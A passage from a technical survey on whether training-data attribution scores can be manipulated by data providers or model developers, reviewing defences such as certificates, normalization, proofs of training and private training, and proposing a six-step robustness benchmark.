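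$$L = 2\,\sqrt{s(v)}\,\sqrt{s(z)}\;R, \qquad s(z) = \phi(z)^\top C^{-1}\phi(z)$$

and the interval is $\tau \pm \varepsilon L$. The self-influence $s(z)$ is essentially the example's leverage multiplied by the number of training examples, and $R$ is the square root of the largest self-influence in the training data.

Li and colleagues took a ResNet-18 already trained on other photographs and trained only its last layer, which has 5,130 parameters, on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10. They certified a pair of training images if the two intervals didn't overlap, so that no allowed change could reverse their order. They certified 68.7% of pairs using the covariance distance and 0% using the Euclidean distance. The sensitivity fell by a factor of 76, from about 77 million to about 1 million.

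These figures make the improvement look larger than it is, because $\varepsilon$ means something different in each case. Part of the gain comes from the better geometry, and part from excluding the changes that move scores most.

### Testing the certificate

The interval doesn't cover the score of an example that its own provider has changed. If the provider with the 1 changes it to a 5, the Wasserstein distance is again 0.4, so the interval still runs from 0.5 to 1.3. But the buyer pays for the 5, which scores 4.5. The interval contains only the score that the original 1 would get if the 5 were in the data. The version for neural networks has the same limitation because it holds the scored example's gradient fixed and varies only the covariance.

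A small edit to an image can also move it far in the covariance distance, which compares gradients rather than pixels. An edit that lowers the model's confidence from 99% to 60%, as in the earlier TRAK example, makes the gradient roughly 40 times as long, so an image that was 1 unit from the origin is now about 40 units away. Li and colleagues didn't test any edited images.

The certificate holds only for much smaller moves. The paper's text gives no $\varepsilon$ for the 68.7%, but its formulas limit it. A score can't exceed $\sqrt{s(v)}\sqrt{s(z)}$, so for an ordinary output two intervals always overlap once $\varepsilon$ reaches $1/(2R)$. The reported sensitivity of about a million implies that $R$ is at least 70, which puts $\varepsilon$ below about 0.007. Over 50,000 images, that allows at most roughly 350 units of total movement, while a provider who edited 100 images as in the last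 example would use 3,900.

The formula for $L$ also assumes that every changed example stays within $R$ of the origin. The sensitivity keeps growing beyond that distance, so an attacker who makes outliers has a strong incentive to place them there.

The interval is not a strict guarantee, even for the changes it is meant to cover. It leaves out the $\varepsilon^2$ error. Li and colleagues also cap an output's self-influence at twice the largest value in the training data when the output is very unlike that data. They call this conservative, but lowering self-influence narrows the interval, so the score could fall outside it.

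Holding the trained parameters fixed is a bigger limitation, because a developer who buys edited data trains on it, which changes every example's gradient as well as the covariance. The experiment does not reveal this problem because it trains only the last layer. That is a convex problem, and the first method would have accounted for retraining there. When all of a network's layers are trained, changing only the order of the data can change the scores, as Panda and colleagues found.

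The interval doesn't cover a developer who manipulates the model and leaves the data alone. The Wasserstein distance is then zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point, as if the score couldn't change. In the ten-number example, however, the developer cut the provider's score by a third by adding 0.3 to the mean.

The certificate bounds how far one example's score can shift when other people's data changes slightly and the trained network stays the same. It does not cover a provider's edits or a developer's retraining.

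### Normalizing scores and flagging outliers

Dividing each score by the square root of the example's self-influence comes with a simple guarantee of its own. Take the influence function without its minus sign, so that helpful examples score high. The normalized score is then

$$r(z,v) = \frac{\nabla L(v)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)}{\sqrt{\nabla L(z)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)}} \;\le\; \sqrt{\nabla L(v)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(v)}$$

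The right-hand side depends only on the output and the model, so no edit to $z$ can raise its score above that bound while the model stays the same.

That takes away the reward for longer gradients, but a provider can still change the gradient's direction. Under a top-$k$ rule, the gradient only has to align with the outputs better than the honest examples do, rather than reach the ceiling, and the honest examples may not align very well.

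Normalization adds little computation, but an example that really changes the model a lot loses credit for doing so. The scores still carry information about honest data. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, which involved no attempts to raise scores, used them to study how language models of about 67 million parameters learn 15 grammatical patterns. For each pattern, the researchers removed 60,000 high-scoring sentences that didn't contain the pattern itself, then retrained. Accuracy fell by a median of about 12 percentage points more than when they removed similar sentences at random.

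Another option is to flag examples with high leverage and inspect them. Li and colleagues gave 10% of the CIFAR-10 images wrong labels and ranked all the images by self-influence. The AUROC was 0.970, so a randomly chosen mislabeled image ranked above a randomly chosen clean one 97% of the time. The top 20% of the ranking contained 94.1% of the mislabeled images.

That top 20% is 10,000 images, about 4,700 mislabeled and 5,300 clean. Manipulated images would usually be much rarer than mislabeled ones were here. If a provider had altered 100 images and the same detection rates applied, a buyer would have to inspect nearly 6,000 clean images to find 94 altered ones.

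The same rates probably wouldn't hold against an adversary. A random wrong label makes the model's loss on an image large, and nobody is trying to keep it small. A provider who knows about the check can keep each edit just below the threshold, or submit several versions of the same unusual example. In the one-parameter regression from the last section, the planted point (9, 10) has a leverage of 0.9. With ten copies, each has a leverage of only 0.1, although together they have even more control over the model.

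### Checking how the developer trained the model

Yadav and colleagues suggest two defenses against a developer who changes the model's parameters. The one that takes less computation is to check that the model is at a minimum of its training loss, where the average training gradient is zero. When the developer in the ten-number example adds 0.3 to the mean, the average gradient is 0.3, so the check would detect the change.

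For a convex model, checking the average gradient over the training data comes close to a full guarantee. If the loss curves upward at a rate of at least $m$ in every direction and the average gradient has length $g$, the parameters are within $g/m$ of those that honest training would produce. The check takes one pass over the training data, so the attributor needs access to that data.

The parties must also agree on the loss beforehand. Logistic regression usually includes a penalty on large weights, and a developer who wants larger weights can choose a weaker penalty. The result is similar to multiplying the weights by a constant, but the model passes the check.

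The check is much weaker for deep networks. A developer can search for a minimum of the training loss that gives the attribution scores they want, and an honest developer who stops training early, as is normal for large models, would often fail the check.

The other suggestion is a cryptographic proof of training. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the data without revealing it. The developer then proves that running the declared training procedure on the committed data produces the model, using a zero-knowledge proof that keeps the data and parameters private. The proof is quick to check but slow to produce.

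Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, survey how much computation these proofs require. Most proofs for language models cover low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on and leaves the base model fixed. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes one of the faster systems. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, consider full training too computationally demanding to prove, so they certify only how well the finished model performs on text that an auditor chooses. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ZK-Value*, prove that a marketplace calculated its data-valuation scores correctly.

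| What the proof covers | Model or method | Time to produce | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fine-tuning step | 3 to 13 billion parameters | 122–249 seconds | Xia and colleagues |
| One fine-tuning step | Low-rank add-on, 2,048-token sequences | 17–31 seconds | *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* |
| One full training step | VGG-11, an image network | About 15 minutes | Liang and colleagues |
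| A finished model's results, main operations only | 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters | 41–59 seconds | Liang and colleagues |
| Data-valuation scores | A Shapley-type score based on similarity | Seconds to minutes | *ZK-Value* |

The times come from different hardware and security settings, so they are only roughly comparable. At the rates in the first row, proving 10,000 fine-tuning steps would take two to four weeks on one GPU, while the fine-tuning itself would take well under an hour.

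A full proof of training would stop a developer from raising a chosen example's score, rescaling the model's weights, or secretly making the model unlearn free books. It wouldn't stop a developer who declares the unlearning, or one who trains a hundred models with different random seeds and proves the training of only the one that results in the lowest payments to outsiders. To prevent this selection among seeds, someone else would have to choose the seed after the developer has committed to the data. A proof that covers only fine-tuning leaves the base model unchecked.

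Liang and colleagues' certificate doesn't show how the developer trained the model, and a manipulated model can pass because its claimed results are real. But an auditor could use the certificate to look for unlearning. It would be suspicious if a model predicted famous public-domain novels much worse than other books.

Proofs that the scores were computed correctly address a different kind of cheating, by the party that computes them. In an example from *ZK-Value*, a marketplace divides a million dollars among hospitals and secretly moves 5% of it from a small rural hospital to a large client. The proof would expose this, because the scores have to follow from the data that everyone committed to. But the scores depend on how similar the training data is to the buyer's test data, not on the buyer's trained model, which is why the system can prove them so quickly. The system also doesn't check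 whether the committed data is genuine, so a hospital that faked its records before committing to them gets a valid proof of its inflated score.

*Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel, 2025) presents a method that lets an outsider check a developer's scores by retraining some models. It tests whether the scores predict the results of training on random subsets nearly as well as the best possible scores would. This would catch a developer who halves every score to halve the payments based on them, which a check for consistency alone would miss.

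The number of retrainings grows as $1/\eta^2$, where $\eta$ is how far the prediction error may be above the best possible, but it doesn't grow with the dataset. If each subset contains a random half of the data, a developer could still shift one example's score by up to $\sqrt{\eta}$. Halving this maximum shift takes sixteen times as many retrainings. Karchmer and colleagues treat the training set as fixed, so their guarantee also doesn't cover edits by providers.

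### Stable and private training

A developer can also train the model so that no single example matters much. The standard form is differential privacy, which Do and colleagues note is equivalent to the kind of stability they study. For any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one example, and any set of outcomes $O$, a private training algorithm $M$ satisfies

$$\Pr[M(D)\in O] \;\le\; e^{\alpha}\,\Pr[M(D')\in O] + \delta$$

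A smaller $\alpha$ means stronger privacy, and $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for failure. In practice, the algorithm limits the length of each example's gradient and adds random noise to every update.

Unlike the other defenses, this one limits the removal effect itself, and so limits influence gaming. The limit can be loose, though. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a billion-parameter language model trained with $\alpha = 2$, which still allows one example to raise the probability of some behavior from 12% to 88%. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the largest possible increase would be about 5 percentage points.

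*VaultGemma*'s guarantee also covers only one sequence of 1,024 tokens and counts repeated sequences separately. The exponent $\alpha$ grows in proportion to the number of sequences a provider has, so it is 20 for a provider with ten, which rules out almost nothing. These are worst-case bounds, and the researchers found no memorized text when they tested about a million training samples.

Privacy greatly reduced the model's performance. It answered 11% of the questions in TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, while Gemma 3, a non-private model of the same size, answered 40%. Sinha and colleagues say it is about as useful overall as non-private models from five years earlier. The accuracy theorem of Do and colleagues doesn't show that every stable method must lose this much performance, but so far no private language model has avoided a large loss.

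Private training also doesn't protect the scores. A provider chooses the example that the attributor scores, and a sufficiently unusual example can have a large gradient on any model, including one that learned almost nothing from it. In *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation*, Fu, Wang and Chandrasekaran (2026) examined whether the scores themselves could be made private. They found that common ways of stabilizing influence scores, such as random projections, averaging, or adding a constant to the Hessian, make large values less common but don't bound them.

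Fu and colleagues see a basic conflict between valuation, which measures the effect of single examples, and privacy, which suppresses it. Noise strong enough to hide any one example often destroys the ranking, and rare examples are affected most. A scheme that pays for examples according to the effect of removing them would have the same problem with a very private model, because removing any one example would change little.

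### Rare data and manipulated data

A hospital with the only scans of a rare disease has high leverage because its data is unlike everyone else's, but a provider can also gain high leverage by altering an ordinary scan to look unusual.

Every defense that limits the influence of high-leverage data therefore also harms some honest providers. Normalization removes the extra credit for a large effect, outlier flagging marks the rare scans as suspicious, and private training keeps the model from learning much from them. The buyer is harmed too, because a model needs to get its highly memorized examples right to make few errors on new data, according to a result by Vitaly Feldman that Do and colleagues cite. More accurate scores don't resolve the conflict, since the leverage correction of Rubinstein and Hopkins raises a fake example's score as much as a real one's.

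How much a buyer would lose by dropping such data depends on the dataset. When Li and colleagues removed the highest-scoring images from a smaller CIFAR-10 training set, accuracy didn't consistently fall. They suggest many of those images were outliers, ambiguous or mislabeled. In a collection of medical scans, the same rule might remove the only examples of a disease.

More data can help distinguish real data from fabricated data. If a second hospital independently supplies similar scans, the first hospital's scans are probably real. But the first hospital's data then has less leverage because it is no longer unique. A dishonest contributor can also fake the confirmation by registering under a second name.

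A buyer who wants to pay for rare data without paying for fakes must therefore know where the data came from. Replication-robust payments and Truth-Shapley depend on this too, since both can fail when one seller poses as several. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) groups data by evidence of its origin and calculates Shapley-type values for the groups instead of for account names. In tests on synthetic data, this cut the gain from submitting copies under false names from 1.74 to 0.96, close to the honest level. The paper's bound on what a cheat can gain loosens as the evidence gets worse.

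## The case for and against judging methods on robustness

Whoever runs a payment or audit scheme has to choose an attribution method. Papers that introduce methods usually report how accurate the scores are, but not how easily someone could manipulate them. The argument for measuring robustness separately has four premises:

1. People will use attribution scores where someone gains by changing them.
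2. Those who gain can change the scores with the means they have.
3. Methods differ in how far someone can move their scores.
4. The usual accuracy tests don't reveal these differences.

If all four hold, a buyer who compares methods by accuracy alone may choose one that is easy to cheat. The evidence for motive and means is good, but the evidence that methods differ is much weaker.

### Motive and means

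Stim's license already ties royalties to attribution, and Keating and colleagues list researchers, attribution companies and royalty societies that want to pay authors according to influence. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) notes that when attribution is used for compensation, data providers often act as outside attributors who assess their own data, so the people who gain from the scores sometimes compute them too. However, researchers staged all the attacks on payments described so far, and there is no known case of real cheating. The premise that people will manipulate scores for money is therefore a forecast, though a safe one if the payments become large.

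In experiments, data providers, participants in joint training and developers have moved scores in their own favor. Keeping the method secret probably wouldn't stop them. Gao and colleagues point out that the scoring protocol is often public, and that when it isn't, a participant can infer it from repeated results. Keating and colleagues note that a developer would see what it pays after each audit and could learn from that.

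The main gap is scale, since none of the payment experiments used a language model of commercial size.

### Whether some methods are harder to manipulate

The main experiments of Wang and colleagues can't be used to rank attribution methods, because the model and dataset change along with the method. A further experiment on Digits keeps both fixed. The table shows the provider's compensation share before and after each attack, with the ratio in brackets.

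| Attribution method | Shadow Attack | Gain in points | Outlier Attack | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Shapley | 1.52% → 4.35% (2.9) | 2.8 | 1.12% → 2.18% (1.9) | 1.1 |
| Influence function | 4.96% → 10.04% (2.0) | 5.1 | 1.86% → 4.42% (2.4) | 2.6 |
| TRAK | 3.92% → 9.36% (2.4) | 5.4 | 1.60% → 4.12% (2.6) | 2.5 |

Data Shapley is the easiest of the three methods to manipulate with the Shadow Attack and the hardest with the Outlier Attack when the effect is measured as a ratio. It is the hardest with both when the effect is measured in percentage points. Its ratio under the Shadow Attack is high partly because the provider's honest share was so low. The provider had only 30 images, and the reported fractions suggest that the test used about 50 outputs or fewer. With a test that small, even the ranking by percentage points may be due to chance.

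The amount of training data can matter more than the method. When the Outlier Attack was used on TRAK with the same convolutional network, the ratio was 2.0 with 6,000 training images, 6.0 with 11,000 and 25.5 with 16,000, but the gain in percentage points was smallest with 16,000.

Keating and colleagues provide the clearest comparison of two gradient-based methods. With the same model, payment rule and attack, the authors being paid kept 26 cents of each dollar under TRAK and 60 cents under LoGra. The worst-hit author lost 88.6% under TRAK and 43.4% under LoGra. But this is one small study, and with fine-tuning alone the average losses were nearly the same. It also doesn't show which method was closer to the removal effect.

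The differences are clearer among Shapley-type scores. *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for $k$-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (2026) studies a classifier that labels each input using the most similar training examples. Adding useless data cut the original data's total Shapley value by more than 25%, because the useless examples also received credit. The Banzhaf value didn't have this problem.

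The Banzhaf value also tends to change less when someone redefines performance. *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (2025) measured how stable the top-ranked examples were under such changes, with higher scores meaning greater robustness. On the Digits dataset, the Banzhaf value scored 0.57 and Data Shapley scored 0.17. On the Wind dataset, their scores were nearly equal. These tests involved no adversary, but a developer could redefine performance deliberately to manipulate the results.

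However, when a client misreported its data, the Banzhaf value did worse than Data Shapley in two of Zheng and colleagues' three settings. Methods do differ against particular attacks, which a single ranking by robustness would hide, but nobody has shown that one method is harder to manipulate in general.

Testing would still be useful if all methods were equally easy to manipulate. A buyer would then know that switching methods won't help, and that the scheme needs other protection or shouldn't use attribution at all.

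### What accuracy tests miss

The standard accuracy test is the linear datamodeling score, or LDS. As *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) defines it, the tester retrains the model on $M$ random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_M$ of the training data and records each model's output $f_v(S_j)$ for a test example $v$. The attribution method predicts that output by adding up the scores of the examples in the subset. The LDS is the rank correlation between the two:

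$$\text{LDS}(v) = \rho\Big(\big\{f_v(S_j)\big\}_{j=1}^{M},\; \Big\{\sum_{z\in S_j}\tau(z,v)\Big\}_{j=1}^{M}\Big)$$

The tester then averages this over many test examples.

Even if the data contained manipulated examples, the LDS might barely change. Suppose there are 10,000 training examples, half of which raise an output by 1 unit each while the other half lower it by 1, and the effects simply add up. A method that scores every example correctly has an LDS of 1. Now a provider with 100 helpful examples tricks the method into giving each of them a score of 3. On random halves of the data, the correlation falls only to about 0.98, because the other 9,900 scores are still right. But under a top-100 rule, the provider's share of the payment for this output rises from about 2% to 100%. (Real scores vary more, so the jump would usually be smaller.)

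In practice, the LDS doesn't include even this much manipulation, because testers use ordinary data and honestly trained models.

Accurate methods may still tend to be robust. An adversary could not distort the scores of a method that was accurate for every possible dataset and model. No study appears to have measured both accuracy and manipulability across the same set of methods, so the evidence is indirect.

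Some evidence suggests that accuracy and robustness go together. *Daunce* (2025) introduces a method that had a higher LDS than TRAK and LoGra on CIFAR-10. Scaling all gradients to the same length improved the method. This scaling also removes the advantage of long gradients, which the Outlier Attack exploits, so a change that improved accuracy may also have made the method harder to manipulate.

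Other evidence suggests that a good LDS is weak evidence of how a method handles hostile data. *Traceprop* (Nautival, 2026) describes a faster way to compute influence scores that matched the LDS of LoGra's software on a small language model. But gradient-based attribution was no better at finding planted or mislabeled examples than ranking examples by gradient length or by similarity inside the model.

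Li and colleagues call TRAK accurate but fragile, but they measured the two properties on different models, so they don't supply the missing evidence that a method can be both. They tested accuracy with a small network on MNIST, where removing high-scoring examples raised the test loss 2.1 times as fast as removing random ones. Their claim of fragility rests on a worst-case bound for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 that was too loose to certify any ranking, rather than on a successful attack.

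Accuracy and robustness can conflict, as a simple case from statistics shows. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) considers averaging scores over several models, as TRAK does, though the paper's scores are for input features, not training examples. The mean is the most precise unbiased estimate, but one corrupted model can shift it by any amount. The median withstands corruption of up to half the models, but it needs about 57% more models to be as precise, so a test on uncorrupted models would favor the mean.

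### The debate about input features

Researchers have already had a similar debate about explanations that score the parts of an input, for example by highlighting the pixels that mattered most when a network classified a photo as a dog. In 2019, the year they proposed Data Shapley, Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou showed with a colleague that tiny changes to an image can greatly change which pixels the explanation highlights without changing the prediction. Other researchers then developed metrics for the robustness of these explanations, and recent work has found serious flaws in the metrics.

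One flaw is that a useless network can look perfectly robust. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026) compared several ways of making explanations less sensitive to small changes in the image. The lowest sensitivity for ResNet-50 came from replacing the network's activation functions with smoother ones after training. This cut sensitivity from 0.61 to 0.00, but accuracy fell from 77% to 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes. Mehrpanah and colleagues therefore warn against relying on a single robustness metric and report accuracy and training time alongside it. Improving robustness doesn't always reduce accuracy, though. Training with a higher learning rate cut sensitivity to 0.10 and raised accuracy to 83%.

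A robustness metric can also measure the network instead of the explanation method. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, tested the same methods on well-trained and badly trained networks. On CIFAR-10, Integrated Gradients ranked last in robustness on a common metric for a network with 83.9% accuracy, but fourth for one with 56.9%. On chest X-rays, another method fell from third for the well-trained network to last for the badly trained one.

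The reason, according to Kiourti and colleagues, is that the usual metrics compare images that look alike to people, even if the network treats them differently. In one of their examples, the network misclassified about half of the copies of an image after faint random noise was added, and a correct explanation should change for those copies too. Their metric compares only images for which the network's output is also similar, and it ranked the methods in the same order for both kinds of network.

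They also found that SmoothGrad, the second most robust method, had the lowest fidelity. Fidelity measures how well the scores predict the drop in the network's output when someone removes parts of the image, much as the LDS does for training data.

These problems also apply to training data. A method that gives every training example the same score cannot be manipulated, but it is also useless, so a robustness figure means little without an accuracy figure. Wang and colleagues' results with different amounts of data suggest that robustness figures may depend as much on the test setup as on the method.

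But training-data attribution has an advantage over input-feature attribution, which often has no known correct answer, as Kiourti and colleagues note. A tester can measure the effect of removing training data by retraining the model without it, then use that measurement to check whether a change in the score was justified.

### Testing the method or the whole scheme

How much a manipulator can gain depends not only on the attribution method but also on the payment rule, who trains the model and whether anyone checks the sellers' identities. If a market divides a fixed pot among anonymous sellers, copying data can be profitable however accurate the scores are. Gao and colleagues blame the success of their attack on paying for marginal improvements, not on any one formula. Diehl and Wilson argue that whoever defines the performance measure should have to justify it.

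Keating and colleagues likewise want payment mechanisms under which the developer has no reason to cheat. They propose testing new mechanisms on the assumption that authors, companies and users all follow the rules while pursuing their ordinary interests. They say they aren't arguing against every form of attribution-based payment.

This is a good reason to test whole schemes, but someone still has to choose the method within a scheme. In Keating and colleagues' experiment, authors kept more than twice as much under LoGra as under TRAK, which would matter to a royalty society choosing between the two. It therefore makes sense to report robustness for a method together with a payment rule and a type of manipulator.

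### Influence that has really changed

A faithful method's scores have to change when removal effects change, even if someone changed those effects dishonestly. Do and colleagues' pseudoinverse images, for example, actually raise memorization. A method whose scores didn't reflect this increase would be wrong, and a test that rated it higher as a result would favor methods that ignore the data.

Measuring only how far a score moves would be misleading, as the model that averages ten numbers shows. When the provider replaces a 1 with a fake 5, its score rises by 0.36 but is still only 10% below the removal effect, as it was before. When the developer instead shifts the mean, the provider's score falls by just 0.03 but ends up 40% below the removal effect. Judged by movement alone, the fake 5 would count as a failure of the method twelve times as serious as the developer's shift.

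*The Attribution Impossibility* describes a related conflict for input features. No ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are strongly correlated. Suppose two features carry the same information, and two equally good models each rely on a different one. A faithful ranking would differ between the models, so it would not be stable. Ranking the features as tied would avoid the conflict but leave the ranking incomplete. Two nearly identical songs in a training set probably create the same difficulty when a developer can choose between models.

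Robustness tests should count only the change in a method's error. Robustness then means staying accurate when a manipulator has chosen the data or altered the model, so it doesn't conflict with faithfulness. Testing this way takes more compute, because testers have to retrain models to measure the effect of removing data. A buyer may still want to know how much a provider can earn by actually changing its data's influence on the model, but that result shouldn't count against the method's accuracy.

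### Users who trust their data

Many researchers use attribution where nobody has a reason to manipulate the scores. Sindlinger and colleagues, for instance, trained language models with and without sentences containing certain grammatical patterns, to test whether influence functions can find the sentences a model learned a pattern from. For this kind of work, accuracy and speed matter far more than robustness. Nautival's method adds 2.6% to the training time of a billion-parameter model, compared with 10.7% for the rival software, and a robustness test would not measure that difference.

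Requiring every new method to be robust would use up computing time and might push researchers toward corrections that reduce the scores of examples with large, real effects. This objection is valid for users who don't face adversaries, and it is a reason to report robustness separately so that they can ignore it. It doesn't apply to papers that recommend their methods for royalties or for tracing harmful data. Text from the web is a borderline case because anyone can publish it, including people who want to plant harmful examples.

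### False confidence

A published robustness score could make matters worse if buyers mistake it for a guarantee. For example, a tester who tried only the Outlier Attack on Gao and colleagues' second-ranked participant would have concluded that the participant could not gain by cheating, but the attack with generated images did produce a gain.

The choice of measure can have a similar effect. Li and colleagues certified either none or most of the rankings from the same TRAK scores, depending on how they measured distance, and a seller of attribution services would naturally advertise the better result. Methods can also be built to suit a metric. Kiourti and colleagues give the example of GreedyAS, an input-explanation method that directly optimizes one of the robustness metrics and so has an advantage on that metric.

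Not testing can also create false confidence, since buyers may take a high LDS as a sign that a method is safe to use for payments. A failed test is more informative than a passed one. If an attack triples a provider's share, that proves the scheme is vulnerable to it, but a scheme that withstands ten attacks may still be vulnerable to another. Testers can reduce the risk of false confidence by naming the attacks they tried and reporting the largest change any of them caused as a *minimum* for what a manipulator could do.

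## How a benchmark could test robustness

The main attribution benchmarks don't include an adversary, so anyone who wants to know how far a manipulator could move a method's scores has to run the attacks themselves. *dattri* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares methods on images, text and music, mostly by checking scores against retrained models. *OpenDataVal* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) compares eleven methods, most of them Shapley-type or related scores. *quanda* (Bareeva, Yolcu and colleagues, 2024) collects measures that other researchers proposed and supplies the code to run them. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tests methods on practical tasks for language models.

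| Benchmark | What it tests | Closest thing to an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| dattri | Agreement with retraining; finding mislabeled examples | Randomly flipped labels |
| OpenDataVal | Finding wrong labels and noisy inputs; the effect of removing or adding examples in order of value | Random label errors and random noise |
| quanda | Agreement with retraining; finding mislabeled examples and shortcuts; sanity checks | Images from a second dataset |
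| DATE-LM | Choosing training data; finding unsafe examples; tracing facts | Safe examples that resemble unsafe ones |

The quanda paper calls the images from the second dataset "adversarial", but nobody designed them to fool an attribution method. In one version, a model trains on CIFAR-10 photographs and some handwritten zeros, and the test is whether those training zeros get the highest attribution scores when the model classifies another zero.

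DATE-LM comes closest to a robustness test. Its standard safety task hides fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations, and a harder version adds conversations in which requests similar to the unsafe ones get safe replies, such as refusals. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the harder version lowered the detection score of LESS, the gradient-similarity method, from 0.63 to 0.37, where 1 is perfect. The score of WildGuard, a classifier that judges the text directly, fell only from 0.83 to 0.82. The added conversations are ordinary safety data, so examples written to confuse a particular method could probably lower its score further.

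*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a newer benchmark called CATT. The researchers train a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, which it could have learned only from their documents, and change one property of the data at a time. TRAK's recall, the fraction of the right documents that it ranked at the top, fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 when the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50. Adding documents that mimic the test question but concern something else cut recall to nearly zero. The researchers wrote these documents in advance and didn't adapt them to any attribution method.

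A buyer who compares attribution methods only on accuracy might choose the one that is easiest to cheat. In CATT's results, for example, BM25, a standard keyword search, did well throughout because each invented fact has a distinctive name. But a provider who can guess which names users will ask about could add those names to unrelated documents.

Other recent tools mostly address scale. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measures speed on models of up to 110 billion parameters and compares each method's accuracy with the computing resources it uses. *Bergson* (2026) compares summed scores with results from hundreds of retraining runs, and provides a synthetic set of facts for models too large to retrain that often.

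Much of the software for a robustness test already exists. Wang and colleagues ran the Shadow and Outlier attacks on dattri's versions of the attribution methods. Leaderboards are harder to adapt. OpenDataVal's leaderboard accepts a file of results for a fixed dataset, but an attacker has to see how a method responds to changed data. A robustness benchmark would therefore have to collect methods as code that testers can run.

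### Weak attacks and strong defenses

Researchers who study adversarial examples have more experience with such tests. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compares more than twenty ways of training image classifiers to resist small, deliberate changes to an image. It tests each classifier against several attacks, including PGD-10 and AutoAttack. PGD-10 changes the image in ten steps, each of which increases the classifier's error. AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks, is harder to withstand.

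On CIFAR-10, classifiers trained with ELLE classified 50.7% of images correctly under the PGD-10 attack, compared with 48.4% for PGD-AT, the usual but slower training method. Under AutoAttack, a stronger attack, ELLE's accuracy fell to 32.5% and PGD-AT's to 44.3%. Testing with PGD-10 alone would have ranked the two methods in the wrong order.

ELLE's accuracy under AutoAttack had a standard deviation of 25 points over three training runs, which suggests that one of the three classifiers did much worse than the average and got fewer than 10% of images right. The weaker PGD-10 attack did not reveal this failure. Under PGD-10 the standard deviation was only 3.5 points, so the same classifier must have scored at least 45%.

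Tests of attribution probably still use weak attacks. The Shadow Attack, for instance, takes shortcuts such as never retraining its shadow models, and an attacker with more computing power might earn more by avoiding them.

Pan and Yao also hold the network, the training schedule and the data fixed, because all three differ between entries on RobustBench, the best-known leaderboard in the field. A high rank there may therefore reflect a bigger network or millions of extra synthetic images. Pan and Yao report training time and memory alongside robustness, since a defense that takes too long to train is of little use.

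### A test in six steps

A comparable test for attribution could go as follows, with a dishonest data provider as the example.

1. State the manipulator's role, knowledge and budget. The provider might supply 100 of 11,000 images, query the previous model 1,568 times per image and change each pixel by at most 0.03.
2. Give every attribution method the same trained models and data, and every attack the same budget, including the computing time for designing it.
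3. Run two controls. In one, the provider changes pixels at random by the same amount. In the other, nobody changes anything and the developer trains again with a new random seed.
4. Design an attack against each method, then score every manipulated dataset with every method.
5. Repeat the honest and manipulated training with the same set of random seeds.
6. Report the largest effect of any attack as well as the average.

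The budget in step 1 needs numbers. Gao and colleagues define their joint-training attack as keeping the model's accuracy within a small tolerance of its honest value. With a tolerance of one point, only two of their nine main results would count. Four would count if accuracy were allowed to rise. A tester may reasonably allow this, but should decide before running the attack.

Step 4 matters because a change that protects a method against old attacks can expose it to new ones. Yu and colleagues improved several gradient-based methods by removing the confidence factor $1-p$ and averaging only the highest-scoring tokens in each document instead of all of them. Together, these changes raised the recall of the gradient dot product from 0.01 to 1.00 in one setting.

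Removing $1-p$ should also weaken the Outlier Attack and the developer's unlearning attack, since both work partly by changing the model's confidence. A benchmark that ran only those attacks might then rate the improved method as robust. But if ten tokens determine a document's score, a provider who knows this only has to manipulate ten tokens. This attack is untested and might fail, but a benchmark should include it before rating the method as robust.

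Attacks designed for other methods are still worth running. They take little extra work once the manipulated data exists, and sometimes one of them beats the attack designed for the method being tested, which means the designed attack was too weak. They also cover the case where a data provider doesn't know which method the developer uses.

The number of seeds needed depends on how small a difference the tester wants to detect. Suppose a provider's share varies by 0.3 percentage points from one training run to the next. With three honest and three manipulated runs, the difference between their averages has a standard error of about 0.24 points, and with ten of each it is about 0.13. Using the same seeds for both should reduce the error somewhat. The Outlier Attack added 0.81 points on ResNet-18. Three runs of each would probably be enough to detect a gain of that size, but might not be enough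 to tell which of two similar methods resisted the attack better.

Reporting the largest effect among several attacks tends to overstate it. If a tester tries five attacks that do nothing and uses three runs for each, chance alone will make the best one appear to add about 0.2 points, and this error grows with the number of attacks. The tester can avoid it by picking the strongest attack with one set of seeds and measuring its effect with another.

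### What to measure

The simplest measure is the change in the manipulator's compensation share, in percentage points, minus the change that random edits produce.

For a developer who promotes chosen examples, the natural measure is the fraction of those examples that reach the top $k$ while the model loses no more than a fixed amount of accuracy. The limit matters because Yadav and colleagues' attack succeeded more often without one.

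For tracing harmful data, the tester can measure the fraction of planted examples that a method misses at a fixed false-alarm rate. They read down the method's ranking until they have passed a set number of harmless examples, and count the planted examples they haven't reached as missed. With 50,000 training examples and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, they stop after 50 harmless ones. The tester should use the ranking from the manipulated data, so that a planted example counts as missed whether the attacker lowered its score or raised the scores of harmless examples. Fixing the rate also prevents a method from looking good just by flagging half the dataset.

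None of these measures shows whether the score or the model's real dependence on the data has changed. For that, the tester needs distortion, which is the share by score minus the share by removal effect:

$$D = c_{\text{score}} - c_{\text{removal}}$$

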